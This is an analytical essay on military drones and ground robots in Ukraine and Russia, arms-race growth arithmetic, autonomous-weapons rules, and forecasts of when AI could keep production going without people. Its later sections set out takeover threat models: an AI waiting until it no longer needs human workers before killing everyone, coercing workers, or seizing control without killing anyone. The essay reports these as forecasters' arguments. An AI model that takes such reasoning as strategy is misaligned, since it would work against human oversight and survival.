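### What carries over from civilian robots

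Military robots contain many of the same parts as civilian ones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) analyses 705 processors, memory chips and sensors from Russian drones and other unmanned systems. More than half came from companies based in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. A country that makes civilian robots therefore already has suppliers for many of the parts needed for military robots.

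Assembly lines can also change products. American car factories made military vehicles during the Second World War, and Denain and Rivière note that this output dropped sharply as soon as demand ended. Russia's Molniya drone, by contrast, began in small workshops, where civilian engineers and volunteers developed it. The state paid for mass production once the drone had worked in battle. A factory that makes humanoid robots could probably switch to wheeled military robots fairly easily, because it already buys and tests motors, batteries and cameras.

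A country could end up with plenty of robots and too little ammunition for them, because munitions come from a separate industry. Robot factories don't use explosives, which chemical plants make under their own safety rules. American and European output of artillery shells took about 16 months to double after the invasion of Ukraine, although armies wanted far more.

Software for navigation and object recognition carries over well to military robots. Bondar finds that Russia's most successful military AI comes from companies that also sell to civilians, because those companies have more data and more chances to test. But military robots have to deal with camouflage and decoys, which warehouse robots don't face. Their mistakes are also more likely to kill people.

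Communicating with robots is much harder at the front than in a factory with a steady network. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio links and satellite navigation. Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* reports that during a Ukrainian offensive in 2026, one corps set up radio beacons on the ground to keep its drones flying. An army also has to keep track of its machines. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and tracks them with a program called Delta, which also stops them from getting in each other's way. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argues that the United States has nothing as good because each service and each manufacturer builds its own system.

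Ground robots need mechanics near the front, unlike attack drones, which fly once and need hardly any maintenance. Swappable modules would help with repairs, as they do in factories, but a robot that breaks down under fire may be lost because nobody can safely reach it.

Armies also have to work out tactics and train operators, and a robot factory can't help much with that. Bondar considers private drone schools one of Russia's main advantages, because they add new models to their courses quickly and pass operators' complaints straight to the engineers.

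### Why drones come first

A small drone is much easier to make than a humanoid. It has no hands, and because its motors turn the propellers directly, the shortage of precision gearboxes doesn't limit production. Denain and Rivière expect propellers and possibly chips to run short first, but propellers are much easier to make than gearboxes. Drone makers also don't have to wait for large plants to be built.

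Drones can also fail far more often than factory robots and still be useful. A robot that fails once in 50 attempts keeps interrupting a production line, but an army can send another drone when one fails. If half of its drones miss, it needs twice as many, which is affordable as long as they are cheap. A drone that flies once doesn't need a joint that lasts 10,000 hours, so its maker can skip long endurance tests and change the design often. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, more than six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

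People assemble the drones, mostly from parts that other companies make, so none of this requires robots that make robots. An attack drone also adds nothing to industrial capacity, because it can't mine, build or repair anything and usually destroys itself. Rapid growth in drone production is therefore weak evidence that self-expanding production is close.

### How many drones armies get

President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and plans to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told UA.News that 8 to 9 million of the drones planned for 2026 are FPV drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. He said factories make even more bombers and interceptors, but that would put the total well above Zelensky's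 10 million.

In roughly the first nine months of 2026, Ukraine's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). This figure measures deliveries to one agency, not production as the headline suggests, and some of the growth may come from military units that used to buy their drones elsewhere. If production had grown as fast, it would have doubled about every six months. Denain and Rivière's estimate that FPV drone production worldwide grows by only 1.32 times a year now looks much too low. Their total of 16 million drones of all kinds for 2025 may also be too low, since Ukraine alone now claims more than 60% of that number.

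Russia has a target of 130,000 large unmanned aircraft a year and presents the programme as mainly civilian. Bondar thinks such investments very likely benefit the army. In October 2025, Russia used about 5,300 long-range attack drones of the Shahed type against Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 missiles. At that rate, it would need about 64,000 of these drones a year.

China probably has the greatest potential to produce military drones. Its companies, above all DJI, make most of the world's civilian drones, and many of their motors and batteries would also suit military models. The government doesn't publish its output of military drones, so outsiders can't tell how much of this capacity the army already uses.

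The United States is far behind Ukraine in the number of drones it makes. The Pentagon started its Drone Dominance programme in late 2025 with about $1 billion, aiming to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine makes 300,000 in 11 days. The Pentagon has ordered 1,320 of the programme's drones from a Ukrainian company.

American plans have since become much larger. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and integrates autonomous systems, started in 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is due to begin limited operations on 1 October 2027,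 according to a memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Senate's draft defence bill would create a similar command, and the Army wants autonomous combat vehicles and mine-clearing machines by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That much money could pay for large factories, but a budget request doesn't show how many drones they will deliver.

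Estimates of drones' role at the front differ partly because they measure different things. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes at over 95%. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and The Straits Times attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to them. Even the lowest figure means drones cause more Russian casualties than all other weapons combined.

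### Robots on the ground

Ground robots spread later than drones, but their use is growing quickly. Ukraine's Delta system recorded 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 19,940 in July, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August. Monthly missions doubled about every four months, though some of the growth may come from each robot making more trips.

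Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies or wounded soldiers. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of the robots' tasks are transport or evacuation and 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. They cover the last few kilometres, where trucks would be easy targets and soldiers used to carry everything on foot.

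Losses of military robots are heavy. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh brought him back after a journey of 64 kilometres. This failure rate would be unacceptable in a factory, but the alternative in this case was to risk several more lives.

Ukraine has taken a Russian position without infantry, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that a later attack without soldiers failed when Russian drones defeated the robots. More often, robots support infantry. In Operation Vivaldi, the 2026 offensive in which the corps used radio beacons, large drones carried ground robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions, while other robots cleared mines,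 laid mines and brought supplies. Ryan, a former Australian general, says the machines complemented traditional units without replacing them.

Zelensky ordered 50,000 ground robots for the army in April 2026. Mint's *Unmanned frontline* reports that the corps that led the offensive hopes to replace about a third of its frontline troops with unmanned systems by the end of the year. It also cites Reuters' view that robots still move too poorly, and factories still make too few of them, to replace infantry altogether.

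These machines mostly have wheels or tracks. Armed robots with legs are at a much earlier stage. China's army showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia in 2024, and the US Army tested an armed one in Saudi Arabia the same year. Foundation, an American start-up, is developing a humanoid called Phantom for military use. Legs help on stairs and in rubble, but a wheeled robot can carry far more for its price. One Ukrainian model carries 300 kilograms over 37 kilometres. A humanoid would be most useful for work that needs hands, such as loading weapons or repairing vehicles, which robots still do badly.

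### How much runs without an operator

Most military robots are remotely controlled. According to CSIS, a typical drone strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the drone and a commander to decide whether to attack. If every strike needs a crew that size, doubling the number of strikes requires twice as many people, however many drones the factories make.

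A person picks the target, and AI already steers some drones for the last stretch of the flight, for example the final 500 metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. A Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025 after losing contact with its pilot. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that no reliable counts exist, but that drones with such guidance are probably a small percentage of the millions used so far.

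A few drones may also choose their own targets. Ukrainian engineers who took apart Russian V2U drones found an Nvidia computer for AI software. Versions from late 2025 had no radio equipment that would have let an operator intervene. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. But the later CSIS paper, which she co-wrote, states that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish, and that the V2U comes closest. The disagreement is largely about definitions. A drone that picks a target in an area chosen by people is autonomous under the American definition, even though people planned most of its mission.

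The evidence for a Ukrainian case is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in 2024. McAuliffe, apparently discussing the same test, points out that the drones may have been programmed in advance, in which case they didn't really choose their targets.

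In July 2026, a partly autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. People had chosen the general area to strike, and software chose the exact point. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side. He expects drones to need human operators for years.

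AI also helps armies choose targets, which doesn't require making more robots. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, a system called Maven reportedly helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large military could staff. If software found 100,000 targets a day for mass-produced drones, the same checks would take 12,500 people, and commanders would be much more tempted to skip them.

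### What a two-year lead is worth

War planners once paid for input-output tables because they wanted to know how quickly industry could switch to arms. Binder uses the same tables to argue that an automated economy could produce more of every weapon than any rival. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years earlier makes four times as much. More generally, a lead of *L* years with a doubling time of *T* years multiplies output by 2^(*L*/*T*):

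| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 4 years | 256 times | 16 times | 4 times |

This assumes that both countries start at the same size and that growth is fast from the first day. But Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Six years after the start, the leader would therefore have four times its original electricity and a rival two years behind would have twice its own, giving the leader twice as much as the rival. A fourfold lead would come only later. Machinery would grow faster than electricity, so the gap in weapons could open sooner.

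Weapons production also competes with growth. Suppose an economy could grow at 0.8 a year if it reinvested everything. If it spent half its output on weapons for four years, it would end up with weapons worth about 3.9 times its original industrial capital. If it built only industry for three years and only weapons in the fourth, it would end up with 8.8 times, or 4.4 times if switching the factories over took half of the fourth year.

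A government that expected war in four years would thus do best to build factories first. But it would have no new weapons for three years, and a rival that saw the factories going up might attack before they were ready. A frightened government would probably arm earlier and expand its factories more slowly, which makes the highest growth rates less likely in a real arms race.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

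Under ordinary exponential growth, a lead stops widening once everyone grows at the same rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) therefore relies on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more AI and robots, which raise output further. In its simplest model, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ produces

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

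after *t* years, where *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any time is *k* times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one country starts twice as large as another, and that they grow at 10% and 5% in the first year. The larger one is three times the size of the other after five years and 11 times after nine. In year ten its output becomes infinite, so the model can't hold for that long, but it doesn't have to if the leader is already far ahead.

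Trade weakens this argument, as Forethought acknowledges. Countries that trade freely grow roughly like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone else formed a bloc, it would be three times as large and would pull ahead. One country or alliance would need more than half of world output to pull ahead this way. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

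A two-year head start could also be just enough for the United States to produce more than the rest of the world combined. If American output quadrupled while everyone else's stayed the same, the American share would rise from 25% to 57%. A country that began with 5% of world output would reach only 17% with the same growth, so for most countries even a long lead in robotics would be worth little without large allies.

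Forethought draws a stronger conclusion in the summary of a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage. The figure presumably comes from modern economies taking about 30 years to double. But doubling the number of factories of the same type would produce twice as many drones, not more advanced ones. The claim holds only if the larger economy also does much more research and keeps the results secret. Binder's growth estimates assume no new technology.

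### How rivals could respond

Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* leaves out military intervention. One reader argues in a comment that even a small nation with a large enough lead in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. Those conditions would be hard to meet, because other governments would have strong reasons to do both.

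Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. A country with a few hundred warheads can threaten terrible damage to an enemy with a hundred times as many drones. If a defence stopped 95% of 300 warheads, 15 would still get through. A much larger industry could build far more interceptors and more machines to search for submarines, so nuclear deterrence might eventually weaken. But the leading country would have to be extremely confident in defences it had never tested in a real nuclear war. If its rival expected to lose its deterrent, a crisis would be most dangerous before the defences were finished.

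Sabotage is easier than nuclear war and more likely. Rapid growth needs huge construction sites, power stations and smelters, which are easy to spot in satellite images. In Operation Vivaldi, Ukrainian drones hit fuel pipelines and supply depots far behind the front, so even a weaker country can damage an enemy's industry. Small drone workshops are harder to find and hit, but a whole economy can't be divided into small workshops. The leading country could spread out its plants and defend them, but this would slow its growth.

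Imported parts give other countries a way to slow the leader without violence. Forethought imagines that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, output everywhere might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. It thinks a country could accept this if its economy then doubled every year or faster, and that a gradual separation would reduce output less. An economy that doubles every year takes 1.6 years to grow threefold and make up the loss. But this assumes it can still grow at full speed without the missing parts. If it can't make the lithography machines for advanced chips, it may first have to spend years learning how.

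Russia's experience shows that goods get through embargoes. American companies made 57% of the processors in Bondar's sample, despite sanctions. Such chips are small, cheap and widely sold. A machine that costs $300 million and needs its maker's engineers to install it is much harder to smuggle, so an embargo would work best on a few large machines.

Copying may be the most effective response. Russia had Iranian help with its long-range drones at first, then built up its own production. It is now developing Svod, its own version of Delta. AI models can spread even more easily than machines. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace research, points out that open-weight models are not subject to export controls and that both states and armed groups can adapt them. Bondar reports that Russian developers are adapting American, French and Chinese models.

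Forethought finds this objection the most convincing. It expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An AI system might, for example, direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, which would cost them a lot of money. Forethought thinks this would take an unusually coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips, or by a small group that has taken power in a coup.

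Even a country that won every battle might not gain control of its enemies. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to achieve its aims. Governing a hostile population takes police, informers and local officials, and flying drones can't replace many of them. More capable ground robots might, but nobody has tried using them this way.

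### Rulers who need fewer people

Binder thinks automation would also change politics inside countries. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over them. If robots did the work and the fighting, a ruler could do without citizens' taxes and military service, much as some rulers with large oil revenues can already ignore their people. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) similarly argues that modern democracy arose from unusual conditions that may not last. Palladium's *War by Other Means* predicts that governments will rely on a much smaller group of people for both labour and war.

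Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and many rulers have fallen because their army would not defend them. A robot army would obey whoever controlled its software. A ruler would then need the loyalty of only a few hundred technicians and commanders, who would be much easier to watch or bribe than hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

Drones don't yet have this effect. They reduce the need for infantry but create a need for pilots, engineers and instructors. Russia expects to need a million civilian and military drone specialists by 2030. And as long as factory workers and mechanics make and repair the machines, they could go on strike. A ruler might therefore still depend on workers long after machines have replaced soldiers.

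Oil revenue doesn't always make governments unaccountable. Norway has plenty of it and is a stable democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests the rules in force before automation matter a great deal. Parliament could require several independent bodies to approve any use of robots against citizens, or citizens could own shares in the automated factories. Such rules would be much easier to introduce while the government still needed people to work and fight. They would also have to prevent the separate danger of AI systems taking control for themselves.

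### Rules for military and foreign robots

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up an international instrument within two years but did not decide whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a treaty.

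The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations. Countries could negotiate outside the convention, where they would not need Russia's or America's consent, but a treaty without the main military powers would not cover most of the relevant weapons.

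In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomous weapons since 2012. It defines them as weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires human judgement over the use of force and extra reviews for many such weapons, but doesn't ban them. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS wants the definition to include software that chooses targets and commands other weapons, which would cover future versions of systems such as Delta or Maven. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a smaller update, but also considers the disagreement over what counts as autonomous a serious problem.

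All these rules concern how weapons choose targets, not how many a country may build. They wouldn't limit remotely controlled drones, which account for nearly all of today's production. They would also be hard to enforce. Ukrainian firms sell AI modules that fit many drones, so an inspector who counted drones in a warehouse couldn't tell how many would need a pilot. A limit on production would be easier to check for large ground robots than for small drones, but no government has seriously proposed one.

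In 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. The promise doesn't stop customers from adding weapons later, and a government that needed robots in a war could override it.

Rules on foreign robots are mostly about spying and dependence on foreign suppliers. A 2023 American law bars federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models, with some exceptions. The American Security Robotics Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would extend the ban on federal purchases to Chinese ground robots, including humanoids. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots threaten national security. Such restrictions may help American manufacturers in the long run, but at first they make robots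 and their parts more expensive, because so many come from China.

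## When AI systems could keep production going without people

AI systems depend on people to make their chips and keep their power stations running, just as a ruler with a robot army would still depend on people to build and repair the robots. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes the end of this dependence as a milestone for forecasters. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could survive and keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans had died.

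The definition covers the AI systems and all the mines, factories, power stations and robots that support them. In the NASA team's terms, this part of industry would need 100% closure. It wouldn't need restaurants or shoe factories, but it would need to produce every chemical that chip plants use, including obscure ones.

According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, buildings and chips they run on just to keep running. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build more data centres and power stations.

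To keep production going without people, AI systems would need robots already in place as well as the ability to do the work. If people were still running every power station when they died, even a very capable AI might lose its electricity before it could build robots to replace them. Cotra expects the delay between AI systems being able to do a job and being used for it to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which adopts new technology quickly and faces little regulation. Such a short delay is plausible for chip design but less so for mines and power stations, which governments regulate heavily.

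### Why an AI would need living workers

Self-sufficiency matters for catastrophic risk because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy its own support. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this argument in reply to the idea that a powerful AI might kill all people at once and without warning. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems need electricity, working chips and repairs.
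2. People do essential work at many stages of supplying these things.
3. If those people died, the supply would stop and the AI systems would eventually fail.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.
5. Such an AI therefore has a strong reason not to kill everyone until machines can do the work.

RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, writing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lists the ability to carry on without people among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. He thinks an attempt would fail if any of them were missing.

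The argument does not apply to an AI that has no long-term goals, or to one that wrongly believes it can manage without people. AI Impacts accepts this and compares such a case to murder-suicide. A careful AI could practise the necessary skills first, but AI Impacts replies that people would notice an AI making chips or running a power grid much more easily than they would detect its intentions. They might still not see anything wrong, because companies want AI to run chip plants and the practice could be part of its job.

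AI systems might also run for years on the hardware they already have. AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip lasts five to seven years. Because the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, roughly 70% of it is less than a year old and has most of its life ahead. During that time, robots could learn the jobs they cannot yet do. But the chips need electricity, and a coal-fired power station stops when nobody delivers coal. An AI could therefore use this time only if it already had enough robots to keep the power on, which is a large part of self-sufficiency.

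Another reply is that people could go on doing the work because an AI forced or persuaded them to. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, answers the objection that AI has no body by pointing out that AI systems could act through human allies and remotely operated machines. AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to get everyone with the relevant skills to cooperate, because they live all over the world. But German-occupied Europe kept its mines and power stations running during the Second World War, although many of the workers hated the occupation.

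The most serious weakness is that an AI could take control without killing people. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and people can't stop them. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees a high risk of this within three years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Both periods end well before Cotra expects self-sufficient AI, so people would presumably still be running the mines and power stations after such a takeover.

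Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI would not need to act quickly once people had permanently lost control. It could become self-sufficient later, as the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* does before it kills almost everyone. An AI's dependence on human workers is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden extinction in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control.

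Even a self-sufficient AI population could fail all at once. Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* points out that robots need chips, which are made in plants that need robots. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 might damage the robots, the chip plants and the power grid while leaving people unharmed. One estimate puts the chance of such a storm at 3 to 10.3% per decade, or about 26 to 66% per century. This gives an AI some reason to keep people alive as a backup, though a shielded store of spare robots and chips might serve the same purpose.

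### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee, a journalist who has long covered driverless cars and robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

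Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough good robot bodies. He considers the human hand far better than any robot's, because picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because of their software, which also held back driverless cars.

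In tests, experts using remotely controlled arms complete tasks that AI models nearly always fail, which supports Cotra's view. But the tests didn't include the hardest repairs, and they don't show how long a robot's hand would last in daily use.

Durability is Lee's other main concern. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. He suggests that copying such abilities might be like building a real bird, which engineers still can't do, although they have built aeroplanes. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however clever its software. Suppose factories make ten million robots a year and nobody repairs them. About 190,000 would be working at any time if each lasted a week, compared with 50 million if each lasted five years. Repairs would change these numbers, but people or machines would have to do them.

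When Cotra asked about extrapolating the growth in production, Lee accepted that production and costs become fairly predictable once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough. He estimated that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. That isn't especially slow, because even if yearly output doubled every year from the 54,000 or so humanoids that manufacturers are on course to make in 2026, they would take about ten years to make a total of 100 million and about thirteen to make a billion. If output kept doubling every seven months, as it does now, they would reach 100 million in about six years.

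Much of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from when each forecaster starts counting. Cotra thinks robots much like today's could become useful with better software, so she already counts the growth in production. Lee would start only once there is a robot as capable, cheap and durable as a human worker, and he doesn't think anyone is close to building one.

Cotra also gives some weight to a route that needs few ordinary robots, in which superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, self-copying machines that are partly biological. Lee thinks enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, but that it could take decades. There is hardly any evidence on how soon such machines could exist, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about how much intelligence alone can achieve.

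### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Lee bases his caution on cases he has followed as a reporter. Six years before the interview, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare in most places. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a mix of repairs, human help and low profit margins.

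Waymo's driverless cars took longer to perfect than early results suggested. Ten years ago the software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. The cars now work, but Waymo still has to build more of them and win approval city by city.

Both cases show that a working machine can take years to spread. They are weaker evidence about an industrial boom, because a robot that delivers lunch saves a few dollars, while one that could do any manual job would be worth far more. A closed factory also has no pedestrians and needs fewer permits than a taxi service. But the slow progress from 99% to 99.99% reliability applies directly, because AI systems running production without people would have nobody to call when a robot got stuck.

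Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, holds a view close to Lee's. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he argues that no laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work. He leaves open whether self-improving AI could be an exception, and Cotra expects something like that.

### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

Even with perfect robots, AI systems would need the knowledge to run the factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of engineers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge that isn't in the textbooks, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI Impacts makes the same point and notes that other organisations have found such expertise difficult to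 copy.

Cotra answers that companies might train AI on this work before any crisis, because automating it would be profitable. She also suggests that future AI might be so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her second answer is limited by the slow pace of chip making. An AI could plan better experiments and run many at once, but it would still wait months for each batch of wafers. If it started from nothing, it might need several successive batches for each of many processes while its existing chips wore out. Training alongside the engineers is therefore more promising.

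It is less clear whether companies will pay for that training. Lee asked why replacing the staff of a chip plant would be hugely profitable if the machines wouldn't run much faster without people. Clara Collier, their interviewer, replied that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build plants outside Taiwan. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, is preparing to make. They agreed that being able to build more plants would be profitable. Lee still suspected that most routine work in chip plants is already automated, which would leave people mainly repairs and expert judgement.

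The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. A small company that makes one valve or chemical may have no money to train an AI, and nobody else may think of doing it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs, much as language models learned coding and essay writing together instead of one at a time. This could work for handling and assembly, but it is less convincing for jobs that depend on a recipe only a few people know.

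### How many people would still be needed

AI systems could become much less dependent on people long before they become self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people and suggests tracking how that number changes. An AI population of millions is realistic, since Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers for tasks that AI can already do.

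Input-output tables offer a way to count all the human work behind a product, including the work of its suppliers and their suppliers, which Albrecht calls "embodied labour" in *You are not a horse*. Suppose chip plants employ 100,000 people and spend half their revenue on supplies. Suppose also that every supplier employs as many people per dollar of sales as the chip plants do, and spends half its own revenue on supplies. The suppliers then employ 50,000 people for this work, their suppliers 25,000, and so on, for a total, including the chip plants, of 100,000/(1 − 0.5), or 200,000.

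Production would still need many people even if most of this work were automated. If it takes 30 million people now, automating 99% of the work would leave 300,000. Getting down to 1,000 would require automating about 99.997%.

Lee doubts that a few thousand people could ever be enough, because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If the supply chain had 20,000 mines, plants and power stations with one such post each, it would need 100,000 people. An AI could lower this number by closing remote sites, keeping stocks of spare parts or running a smaller population, but each of these would slow its growth somewhat.

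The number and the skills of these workers determine how much influence people would keep:

| Workers that AI systems need | What people could achieve by refusing to work |
|---|---|
| Millions, many with special skills | They could stop the supply of power, chips and repairs. An AI would need the cooperation of much of society. |
| A few thousand without special skills | Very little, because an AI could pay or force a small group to work and replace anyone who refused. |
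| None | Nothing. People would need some other means of control, such as physical control of the machines. |

Workers' influence may depend more on their skills than on their numbers, so ten thousand irreplaceable chip engineers could have more influence than a million labourers who follow instructions. AI systems that direct workers through cameras and earpieces, as in the first stage of Forethought's scenario, could therefore reduce people's influence before robots replace anyone. Lee expects that AI could run a whole society this way, given willing workers, at least a decade before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't accept it.

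Refusing to work also requires people to act together. In *AI 2027*, workers come to the special economic zones because the pay is high. Each gains by taking the job, even if together they are giving up their influence.

Employment figures will not show when this influence has gone. In a later post, Planned Obsolescence defines three levels of automation in an industry. At adequacy, machines could just about keep up production without people. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. An AI population that reached adequacy in making its own chips, power and robots would be barely self-sufficient, but companies would still employ many people because output would be far higher with them.

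Cotra therefore expects a period when nobody is sure whether the last workers are essential. Operators could reduce this uncertainty with trial runs that measure how long a mine or chip plant keeps going before someone has to step in. FANUC's robot plant, for example, reportedly ran unsupervised for up to 30 days. But a month-long trial would provide little evidence about breakdowns that happen once every five years.

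### Signs to watch

To judge in the next two or three years whether the ten-year forecast is on track, Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoids and how capable they are. Lee would look especially at their price and how easy they are to repair. If cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands spread quickly, he would see that as a sign he was wrong, because people could redesign many machines with bigger knobs.

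Cotra would also want to know why robot hands are still poor. If an excellent hand could be built for $100 million, the problem is cost, which usually falls as production grows. It would be a bigger problem for her forecast if nobody knew how to build one at any price. She would also make her dates for the robot route later if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. It hasn't so far, as the best scores on the simulated *RoboDojo* tasks have risen steeply since July 2026. Humanoid production is growing fast too, but few of the robots go to factories and warehouses yet.

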